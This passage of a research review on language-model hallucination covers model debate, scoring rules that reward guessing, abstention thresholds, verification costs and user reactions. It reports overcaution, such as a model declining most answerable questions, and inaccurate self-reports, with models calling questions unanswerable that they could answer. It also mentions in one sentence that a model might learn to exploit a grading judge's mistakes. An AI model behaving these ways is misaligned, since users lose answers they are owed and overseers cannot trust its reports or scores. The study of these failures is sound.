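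In one case, the first debater mistook a speedometer on a bicycle's handlebar for a clock. It changed its answer after questions drew attention to the object's buttons, screen and position.

The table shows accuracy on POPE. "Self-questioning" is the same procedure with a single model.

| Model | Absent objects chosen | Direct answer | Self-questioning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | At random | 85.2% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
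| | To be misleading | 82.2% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | At random | 85.8% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| | To be misleading | 83.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The gains over a direct answer are consistent but small, at two to three percentage points. With GPT-4o, debate mainly made the model answer "no" more often. On the misleading questions, the share of real objects it recognized fell from 78.9% to 73.5%. Answering "no" more often helps correct for invented objects, but it is different from considering more interpretations of the image.

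The third step hides part of the first debater's reply because the second debater quickly gave in when it saw the whole reply, including mistaken details about position. Most open models of the time could not sustain a debate, partly because they agreed too readily.

Later research treats this as a general weakness. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe "blind conformity", in which models in the minority abandon their own reasoning to match the majority. They also argue that sharing only confident answers can worsen the problem, because models are often confident when they are wrong. They train one component to choose which of the other models' answers each model sees, and another to adjust how much randomness each model uses. They report higher accuracy on mathematics and question answering while using less text, but those tasks do not test whether a debate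 preserves a second valid interpretation.

Conformity is a serious problem for using debate to correct narrow interpretation. Suppose each of three models independently has an 80% chance of reading "the dog" as the brown one. If the minority always adopts the majority's reading, the group will settle on the brown dog about 90% of the time, so debate makes the favoured reading more dominant. A defender of debate can reply that the models should first record their readings separately, as in Lin and colleagues' first step, and that the system should show the user every reading the image supports. The method would then no longer depend on the models reaching agreement.

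### Which failures the argument covers

A question about a rare fact, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, is the clearest counterexample to the general claim that models fail by settling on one interpretation. The question has only one reading, and on OpenAI's account of rare facts, a model gets it wrong because it lacks the answer, so offering it more interpretations would not help.

Some errors about rare subjects fit the argument better. When the model replaced Elon Ganor with Elon Musk, it seems to have answered about a more familiar person who fitted part of the description. The prompt contained enough information to rule out Musk, and restating the subject before answering might help.

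Lamba and colleagues note that ambiguous prompts generally lead to inconsistent or unstable outputs rather than one fixed answer. A model that divides its probability between two readings will give varied answers, which agreement-based methods can detect. The argument matters most when every sample follows the same reading, and when the drafter and the checker share the same bias.

| Failure | Example | Does settling on one reading explain it? | Useful response |
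|---|---|---|---|
| The request leaves several readings open | Two dogs in a photo | Yes, if the model could have noticed the other reading | Ask, or answer for each reading |
| The context settles the meaning, but the model takes another | A riverbank read as a financial bank | Plausibly, though the evidence is mostly correlational | Check the answer against the words that settle the meaning |
| A familiar subject replaces a rare one | Elon Musk for Elon Ganor | In part | Restate the subject and look it up |
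| The model lacks the fact | An obscure person's birthday | No | Search or abstain |
| The model misperceives the input | A ski pole taken for a fork | No, unless the image itself is ambiguous | Look again at that part of the image |
| The model adds what usually goes with a scene | A laptop assumed from a keyboard | No, and seeking more associations can make it worse | Check each object against the image |

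These studies don't show how common the cases in the first two rows are in everyday use. TRIAD and Ambrosia contain inputs that researchers chose or wrote for their ambiguity, and Bhatia and colleagues used prompts in which one small cue decides the meaning. A sample of real conversations, with a record of what each user meant, would give a better estimate.

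## How abstention and verification are evaluated

Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, which system scores higher depends on how many points a wrong answer loses.

| Points lost per wrong answer | System A | System B |
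|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 45 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | −20 | 30 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy, and A easily beats B because it gives 25 more right answers. A also gives 25 more wrong answers, so the two tie when the penalty is 1 point per wrong answer. At a penalty of 3, A scores less than the 0 it would get by declining every question.

Penalizing errors can also reverse the ranking in real comparisons. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version that can abstain when it is not certain enough. Without a penalty, the ordinary model scored 14.31 and the abstaining version 13.98. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the ordinary model scored −1.38 and the abstaining version −0.78. The difference in their answers was tiny. The scores imply that, on a test of about 30 questions,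 the abstaining version averaged 0.33 fewer right answers and 0.93 fewer wrong ones.

The penalty also affected how long the model should reason. With no penalty, the abstaining version scored highest with its full budget of 31,000 tokens. With a penalty of 1, its score peaked at 6.91 after 11,000 tokens and then fell below zero, probably because with more reasoning it tried harder questions and got many of them wrong.

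### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly more than "I don't know". OpenAI's researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is about the answer. If two models have the same knowledge but only one abstains when it is uncertain, the one that guesses will have higher accuracy.

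In a review of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for abstaining. These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, in which models fix software. The exception is WildBench, where a model grades each response from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The researchers therefore argue that adding another hallucination test would do little while developers compete on tests that reward guessing. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which notes that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Better models would not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI points out that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no answer. A model that searches the web still scores higher by guessing whenever its search fails.

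In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. If the penalty equals the credit, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both below the zero they would get by declining every question.

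The evidence that grading causes models to guess is less direct. The proof shows which strategy scores highest on a test, but not how far developers train models to do well on such tests. Training rewards may matter more. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers typically uses the same scale, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining during training either. However, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions, so a developer can evidently release a model that often abstains even when accuracy tables favour guessing.

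### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI's researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The instructions would give a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers in a similar way, including India's JEE for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT.

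Many earlier hallucination tests penalized errors without telling the model. A cautious model scores best if the hidden penalty is high, and one that guesses more scores best if it is low, so no model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt its answers and do best at every level. The researchers who propose stating the penalty also want established tests such as SWE-bench to do so, because developers can more easily ignore a specialist test. They accept that the confidence thresholds these penalties set would be somewhat arbitrary, since the harm of an error depends on the application and the user.

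Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments show why no model is best overall when the penalty for wrong answers is hidden. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.837 per puzzle when errors were not penalized, but −2.36 when each error was penalized 20 points. The copy trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.559 under the 20-point penalty. The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separately trained models.

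Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use a different scale in their 2026 article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. With t = 0.75, a right answer gains 0.25 over abstaining and a wrong answer loses 0.75, which is still three times as much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes Kalai and colleagues' case study of four frontier models. All four abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than a system that declines every question.

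### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. They told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximize their expected score on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong gains an average of 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5, but loses 1.6 at 25 and 9.1 at 100.

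Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to state their confidence. They then calculated how the models would have scored if software had applied the correct threshold to that confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. The table shows five of their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The scores are averages over penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for penalty size. Declining every question scores 0.

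| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. The failure to act is well supported, since even an explicit instruction to base the decision to answer on confidence made almost no difference. The accuracy of the estimates is doubtful on this test. GPT-4.1 mini had a calibration error of 0.84, so its accuracy was far below its stated confidence. The threshold improved every model's score, but none of the ten reached 0, and much of the improvement may have come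 from answering fewer questions.

Moon separates the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. In the main experiment, Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters, under Kalai and colleagues' rule. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates across the 12 versions, along with the rates for two of those versions and two larger models.

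| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | With added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A higher threshold should never make a model abstain less, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it. On 40% of the questions, one version made contradictory decisions that no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could explain, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one.

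Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced average abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that permitted abstention but gave no threshold produced 55%.

To test whether models simply misjudge their chance of being right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of questions, so they could apply a stated probability to some extent, but their abstention rates in the ordinary test barely changed with the threshold.

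These results differ from those in Kalai and colleagues' case study, where frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon used their prompt template, so the wording of the rule is unlikely to explain the difference. Moon also included questions from SimpleQA Verified to allow a comparison with Kalai and colleagues' models, and none of the four finished open models abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. Differences between the models are a likelier explanation. Moon tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and most of the models in the other two studies date from 2025, so current flagships may respond better to the threshold.

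A test that states a penalty will give a low score to a model that ignores it, as intended, and the model's developer then has a reason to improve it. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for the proposal. In Moon's experiment at t = 0.75, one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so a ranking may depend on how the test's designers phrased the rule. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. It would also help to use several wordings and to print, next to each result, the score a model would get by declining every question.

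Laboratories may also keep ranking models by accuracy. OpenAI's researchers recognize that their proposal depends on influential leaderboards adopting it, and a company whose model leads those leaderboards by guessing has little reason to ask for the change.

### Comparing systems at the same answer rate

A score that penalizes wrong answers shows which system is more useful at a given penalty, but not which is better at choosing what to decline. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the TAPS method of training for accuracy and withholding doubtful answers afterwards, explain the difference with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but its accuracy over all questions is 4.95%, compared with 72%. Neither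 the error rate nor the accuracy shows which model abstains better, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly counts it as a right one. A system can therefore improve the second score by declining questions at random. A common compromise, accuracy minus the error share, values an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer. Measuring accuracy only on the questions answered avoids assigning a value to abstention, but it ignores how many questions the system declined.

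For a fair comparison, selective risk should be compared at equal answer rates. The table makes this comparison for three kinds of abstention training, using Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions. The last column shows the risk of the original model, without abstention training, when semantic entropy is used to choose which answers to withhold at the same answer rate. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published answer rates and risks.

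| Training method | Answer rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective risk | Original model's risk at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | 14.7% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% |
| R-Tuning | 32.5% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 41.1% | 34.5% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 50.6% | 30.1% | 20.5% | 40.5% | 46.3% |

UCPO has the fewest wrong answers and the lowest selective risk of the three methods because it answers few questions. The original model with semantic entropy would have made fewer errors at the same answer rate. TruthRL has the largest share of wrong answers, but it is the only one of the three that beats the original model at a matched answer rate. Comparing only the raw figures would therefore wrongly favor UCPO's training over TruthRL's.

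When a system has an adjustable cut-off, researchers can also average its selective risk over every answer rate from 0 to 100%. This average is the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower values are better. It weights all answer rates equally, including ones nobody would use in practice, so a developer who needs to answer at least 80% of questions is better served by looking at that part of the curve. A model with abstention built into its training has one answer rate, so it gives one point instead of a curve. An evaluator can lower that rate by withholding more answers but cannot raise it, because the model wrote no answers to the remaining questions.

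Comparing methods at equal answer rates can also hide a real advantage. Moon compared the added "I abstain" line with an external cut-off on P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. At t = 0.5, the external cut-off answered 46% of the questions and the models with the added line answered 7%. The cut-off scored 0.067 points more per question on Kalai and colleagues' scale and did better for all 12 versions. At equal answer rates, Moon found no clear difference in which questions the two methods chose, so the cut-off's advantage came from answering more of the questions worth answering.

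That result relied on a cut-off set with labelled answers to the test questions. When Moon set the cut-off on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the method scored lower at t = 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question. An evaluation should therefore set the cut-off on separate data, ideally including some that differs from the test data.

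### Questions without a single right answer

All the tests above use questions that have an answer. A model could do well on them and still respond confidently to a question with a false premise or missing information. AbstentionBench, the set of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude, in the words of their subtitle, that "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". Mohamadi and colleagues cite this work among several studies that found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models abstain less than the versions they started from. In their own experiments, reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were no better than others at responding to penalties, and some were among the least responsive.

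This fits the argument about grading, since reasoning training usually rewards right answers and gives no credit for recognizing that a problem cannot be solved. Higher accuracy on mathematics or science therefore doesn't show that a model handles unanswerable questions well. If a test contains only unanswerable questions, a model can get a perfect score by always abstaining, as the GPT-4o models did in Hintsanen's test without context. Evaluators need both answerable and unanswerable questions, preferably in matched pairs.

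Ambiguous questions don't fit the categories of right, wrong and abstaining. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and the answer cannot detect the misunderstanding. If the model instead asks which kind of phone the user means, right-or-wrong grading gives it no credit. If the test stated a penalty for wrong answers, the model could avoid it by asking, but the clarifying question would still earn no more than "I don't know", even though it is much more useful.

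### Deciding what counts as an abstention or an error

Evaluators must sort the responses before they can calculate a score. People do this most reliably, but large tests usually rely on software or another language model. Moon compared three automatic graders with labels based on two blind ratings, one by Moon and one by a Claude model. On 240 randomly chosen responses, the main grader, a Qwen model, matched the labels 97.1% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched them 95.4% of the time. A grader with fixed rules, which compared answers with a list and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, matched them 83.8% of the time.

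Abstentions are hard to detect largely because some never use the expected words. Under the stated rule without the added line, models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of responses, and the Qwen grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions because of their content. For one reasoning model, RL-Zero General, the Qwen grader counted 20% of responses as abstentions, compared with 1% under the first-sentence rule. The choice of grading method also affected Moon's conclusions. With the Qwen grader, models were slightly more likely to answer when their stated confidence exceeded the threshold, but with the fixed rules they were slightly less likely to do so on average.

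High penalties for wrong answers magnify the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, earning 1 point for each right answer and losing 9 for each wrong one. Its true score is 95 − 45 = 50. If the grader marks three right answers as wrong, the score falls to 92 − 72 = 20. Small differences between systems therefore need particular caution. In Moon's comparison of the external cut-off with the added line, regrading two or three of the 500 responses per version in favour of the added line would have erased the cut-off's advantage at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

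A lenient grader encourages guessing. Four of the ten tests that OpenAI's researchers examined use language models as judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right. If the same judge also supplies the rewards during training, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen model to grade answers during training and gpt-oss-20b for the final test.

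Verification systems need the same precaution, because a judge will miss any error it shares with the checker. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study of repairs, a Qwen model selected which claims to delete. The measured reduction in the share of faulty answers was 39 percentage points with a Qwen judge and 26 points with a Llama judge. The shared model family may account for some of that difference.

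### Precision and completeness in long answers

Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect claims. OpenAI's researchers count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, although they acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for text such as a biography. Their rule makes longer answers more likely to count as errors, just as caption-level CHAIR does for longer captions.

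Most researchers measure claim-level precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true or supported by the evidence. Precision alone rewards brevity, just as selective risk alone rewards abstention. A biography with three claims, all correct, has a precision of 100%, while one with 18 correct claims out of 20 has a precision of only 90%, even though it is far more informative.

Completeness, or recall, is harder to measure because there is seldom a list of everything a good answer should contain. A common substitute is to choose a number K of correct claims that a reader would want. Recall is then the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

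F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the three-claim biography has a recall of 0.3 and an F1 score of 46%, while the longer one has a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 95%.

The choice of K can determine whether verification appears to help. The table shows the formula applied to the averages from Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography experiment, so scoring each biography separately could give somewhat different results.

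| Version | Precision | Supported facts per biography | F1, K = 5 | F1, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 55.9% | 9.3 | 72% | 70% |
| Factored chain-of-verification | 63.7% | 7.5 | 78% | 69% |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 8.8 | 83% | 79% |

Both kinds of verification, factored and factor-and-revise, improve the biographies when five correct facts are enough for the reader. When the reader wants ten, the factored version scores slightly worse than no verification, because the facts it loses outweigh its gain in precision. Factor-and-revise scores highest in both cases. Counting facts also treats them all as equally important, so an answer can reach K, the number of facts wanted, with trivia and leave out what the reader most needed to know.

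Mistakes by a model judge usually make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 80% of a system's claims are true, its measured precision will be 82% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3). If 95% of another system's claims are true, its measured precision will be about 92%. The real difference of 15 percentage points shrinks to about 10.

An evaluator can correct for this by having people label a sample of claims. If the judge accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, then

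true precision = (reported precision − b) / (a − b)

For the first system, this gives (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. The correction works only if a and b are right for the system being evaluated. A system that has removed its obvious errors will have subtler ones left, which a judge is more likely to accept, so the evaluator needs a separate human-labelled sample from each system.

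## What the methods cost

Scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't measure how much computation a method uses, how long the user waits, or how much useful material a cautious system withholds. These factors differ widely between methods and determine which method suits which use.

### Calls and waiting time

The simplest measure of work is the number of calls to a model. For an answer with n checkable claims, factored chain-of-verification needs n + 3 calls: one to draft the answer, one to write the questions, n to answer them separately and one to revise the draft. A system that checks claims against documents typically makes the same number of calls (one to draft, one to split the draft into claims, n to judge them and one to edit) and also runs n searches. The table gives the counts for 12 claims and ten samples.

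| Method | Work in general | With n = 12, k = 10 | Steps that must follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 call | 1 call | 1 |
| Repeated samples | k calls | 10 calls | 1 |
| Factored chain-of-verification | n + 3 calls | 15 calls | 4 |
| Checking against documents | n + 3 calls, n searches | 15 calls, 12 searches | 5 |

Semantic entropy adds to the second row, because a model has to judge which samples mean the same. Ten samples form 45 pairs.

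The last column matters for waiting time. The 12 verification questions are independent, so the system can send them all at once. If every call took two seconds, chain-of-verification would take 30 seconds one call at a time but 8 seconds with the questions in parallel. The total work, and therefore most of the bill, stays the same. Users also notice a delay that the table does not show. An ordinary chatbot displays its answer while writing it, but a system that may correct its draft has to hold it back until the check is finished.

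The number of model calls is only a rough measure of computation, since a one-line answer to a verification question takes far less computation than a long draft. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists the extra operations each method needs but warns that these are not comparable measurements of delay.

### Measured times and token counts

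*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how long VeriScore, a checker that uses Google Search, takes to run. For an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore made 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 judgements. This took about 100 seconds altogether, longer than most users would wait for a chatbot's reply.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and judge claims in one pass, using search results for whole sentences. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its overall scores for responses correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. However, it reproduced both the claim and the verdict for only 66% of VeriScore's claims. It gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%. The faster checker is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding which sentence to delete.

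*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports the time and cost of repeated checking with gpt-5-mini. One check took 6.15 seconds, cost $0.006 and had an F1 score of 0.78. Twelve checks raised the score to 0.87 but took 78.55 seconds and cost $0.071. A progressive version scored 0.85 in 14.77 seconds for $0.014. All the methods ran with the same number of parallel requests, so time rose roughly in line with the number of tokens. Running checks in parallel saves waiting time only if the server has spare capacity.

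*Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports a similar burden for a method that rewords a question and compares the resulting answers. On two sets of school mathematics problems, the method took about six to eight times as long as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Because checking takes extra computation, a checker should be compared with other uses of the same computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts every token a method generates, including critiques that the user never sees. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own work did worse than taking the most common of several independent answers using the same number of tokens.

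The comparison also depends on whether the tokens a system reads are included. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system that checks each step of a mathematical solution wrote 44,761 tokens per problem, about as many as eight fresh attempts. It also read 71,628 tokens, and including these raises the equivalent to 19 attempts. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the checker accepted were right, while agreement among eight attempts gave 29 right answers out of 35. The checker's advantage is under two right answers per run, and that comparison leaves out the tokens it read.

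### Checking only the doubtful answers

If most drafts are right, checking all of them wastes effort and risks making some correct ones wrong. Selective checking uses a confidence score to decide what to check. If only four of the 12 claims seem doubtful, chain-of-verification needs seven calls instead of 15. But the score must take few calls to compute, because taking ten samples to find the four doubtful claims would use more calls than the eight saved.

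*EAVer* (2026) applies the idea to factual claims. Its checker groups related claims, searches for evidence only when it can't judge a group confidently without it, and reuses that evidence for later groups. FaStFact, an earlier checker that *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, also skips the search for claims it can judge confidently. Neither checker searches when it is confident but wrong.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, measured the benefit of selective checking on Qwen3 4B. A small classifier predicted from each attempt whether a check would repair it. In a check, Qwen3 4B tested its own answer in at least two ways, for example by substituting it into the original equation. The researchers also gave the model a larger token limit for its first attempt, with no check.

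| Test | Policy | Accuracy | Answers checked | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | One attempt, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| | Check every answer | 75.5% | 100% | 8,125 |
| | Check selected answers | 76.3% | 48.2% | 7,104 |
| | One attempt, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | One attempt, 4,096-token limit | 93.4% | 0% | 1,180 |
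| | Check every answer | 93.4% | 100% | 2,932 |
| | Check selected answers | 94.5% | 3.0% | 1,335 |
| | One attempt, 8,192-token limit | 94.5% | 0% | 1,157 |

Selective checking used fewer tokens than checking every answer, and on MATH500 it also reduced the share of right answers turned wrong from 2.2% to 1.0%. But allowing a longer first attempt worked about as well with even fewer tokens, because many failures were unfinished attempts. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 attempts ran out of tokens, and checking raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Checking all the finished attempts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

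On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% and more than doubled the number of tokens used. Dip and colleagues advise developers to set the first attempt's token limit before adding a checker. That advice fits mathematics better than factual recall, where a longer attempt may give the model no new information. Dip and colleagues did not measure waiting time.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

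*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil, such as using a software package that does not exist, and 91 similar requests that were possible. The models wrote baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and declined 31%.

Two reasoning models sometimes used all their tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, this happened to MiniMax-M3 on 28 of the 361 requests and to MiniMax-M2.7 on ten. When the researchers reran MiniMax-M3's 28 requests with a limit of 131,072 tokens, 23 finished, the longest after 45,977 tokens. The other five reached the new limit without producing an answer.

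These failures hide abstentions that would have been useful to the user. When Dasu and colleagues sampled MiniMax-M2.7's ten cases again, six became refusals. Counting only wrongful refusals also understates how often users get no answer to possible requests. Only one of the 1,547 responses to such requests was a wrongful refusal, but eight of MiniMax-M3's 28 empty responses were to possible requests, which left almost 9% of its possible requests unanswered. Software can easily detect an exhausted budget and should at least report that the model reached no conclusion.

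A simple lookup would catch some errors better than more reasoning would. The five largest models still invented details for 85% of the requests that named non-existent JavaScript or Rust packages. Checking the name in the public registry would show that the package doesn't exist, and would take very little time or computation. These errors matter because an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code.

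### Answers, details and time that users lose

A cautious system also withholds correct answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models declined some questions when the prompt offered "Unknown" as an option. Without that option, they got about 66% of the same questions right, where guessing would give 50%. If every answer was either a guess or one the model could reliably give, the models could reliably answer about a third of the questions they had declined. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they called the question unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time, which would lead a user who believed them to stop looking for an answer.

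A model can score well overall while declining many answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but declined 56.8% of the answerable questions.

Verification more often makes answers less detailed. A filter can meet its error target by deleting every specific claim, which Huang's review describes as the main limitation of conformal methods that remove claims. The remaining text may be accurate but fail to answer the user's question.

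Clarifying questions take up users' attention, and most of them may be unnecessary. If 50 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the clear ones, the system asks 40 useful questions and 95 needless ones. Asking is a good default only if the detector very rarely flags clear requests.

Leaving the checking to users also has a drawback, because they can be expected to catch obvious errors but will miss many subtle ones. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds per description to find a wrong word in short image descriptions. All five people who saw one description noticed that "cloudless" was wrong. Only one in five noticed a false claim that a boat was made of wood, and the median response to it took 2.3 seconds.

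### How people respond to abstention

In one experiment, Nahar and colleagues compared how 599 American participants reacted to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Each participant read replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. One group saw no abstentions, and the others saw either two or four. Some abstentions were just "I'm unable to answer that question", while others added that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

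Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong answers, and least with abstentions. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate on average, so they did not simply mistake them for right ones. Satisfaction with an abstention without an explanation was about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding an explanation raised this to 1.91 when there were two abstentions, but only to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

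Abstaining also did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Abstentions did not significantly lower the rating of the system as a whole, but people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These ratings are a problem for developers who train models on user preferences, because that training could reward a confident guess over an honest abstention. But participants in this experiment had nothing at stake, and they might have valued an abstention more if they had to act on a wrong answer. The replies were also written in advance, so participants couldn't rephrase a question or ask for a source.

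A field study suggests that users' reactions to abstention depend on the setting. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila et al., 2026) followed more than 2,200 users of AVA, an assistant that answers from over 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports do not support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", explains why and suggests another way to ask. In 20 interviews, the researchers found that users took these replies as signs of what the system covered and whether they could trust it. These users were professionals who needed evidence they could cite, and AVA linked its answers to specific pages. The study did not compare AVA with a version that always answered, so it cannot show how much of the trust came from the abstentions.

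A model can express doubt within an answer instead of abstaining or answering confidently. Karnatak and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers and improved people's accuracy.

### Effects on creativity and safety refusals

Methods that reduce hallucination can also change how varied a model's output is. Banerjee and colleagues found that chain-of-verification made programs and stories more varied. DoLa, which favours words that gain probability between an earlier layer and the last one, usually made the output less varied. The largest drop was about 8%, in stories by a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested document retrieval on programs only and found little consistent effect.

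"Creativity" has a narrow meaning here. For programs, it is the share of techniques that do not appear in a set of human solutions, and programs that fail their tests still count. For stories, it is the share of word sequences that do not repeat. Chain-of-verification also has the model rewrite its draft, so the extra variety may come from rewriting rather than from checking facts. The changes were mostly small, but they are a reason to test a method before using it for brainstorming.

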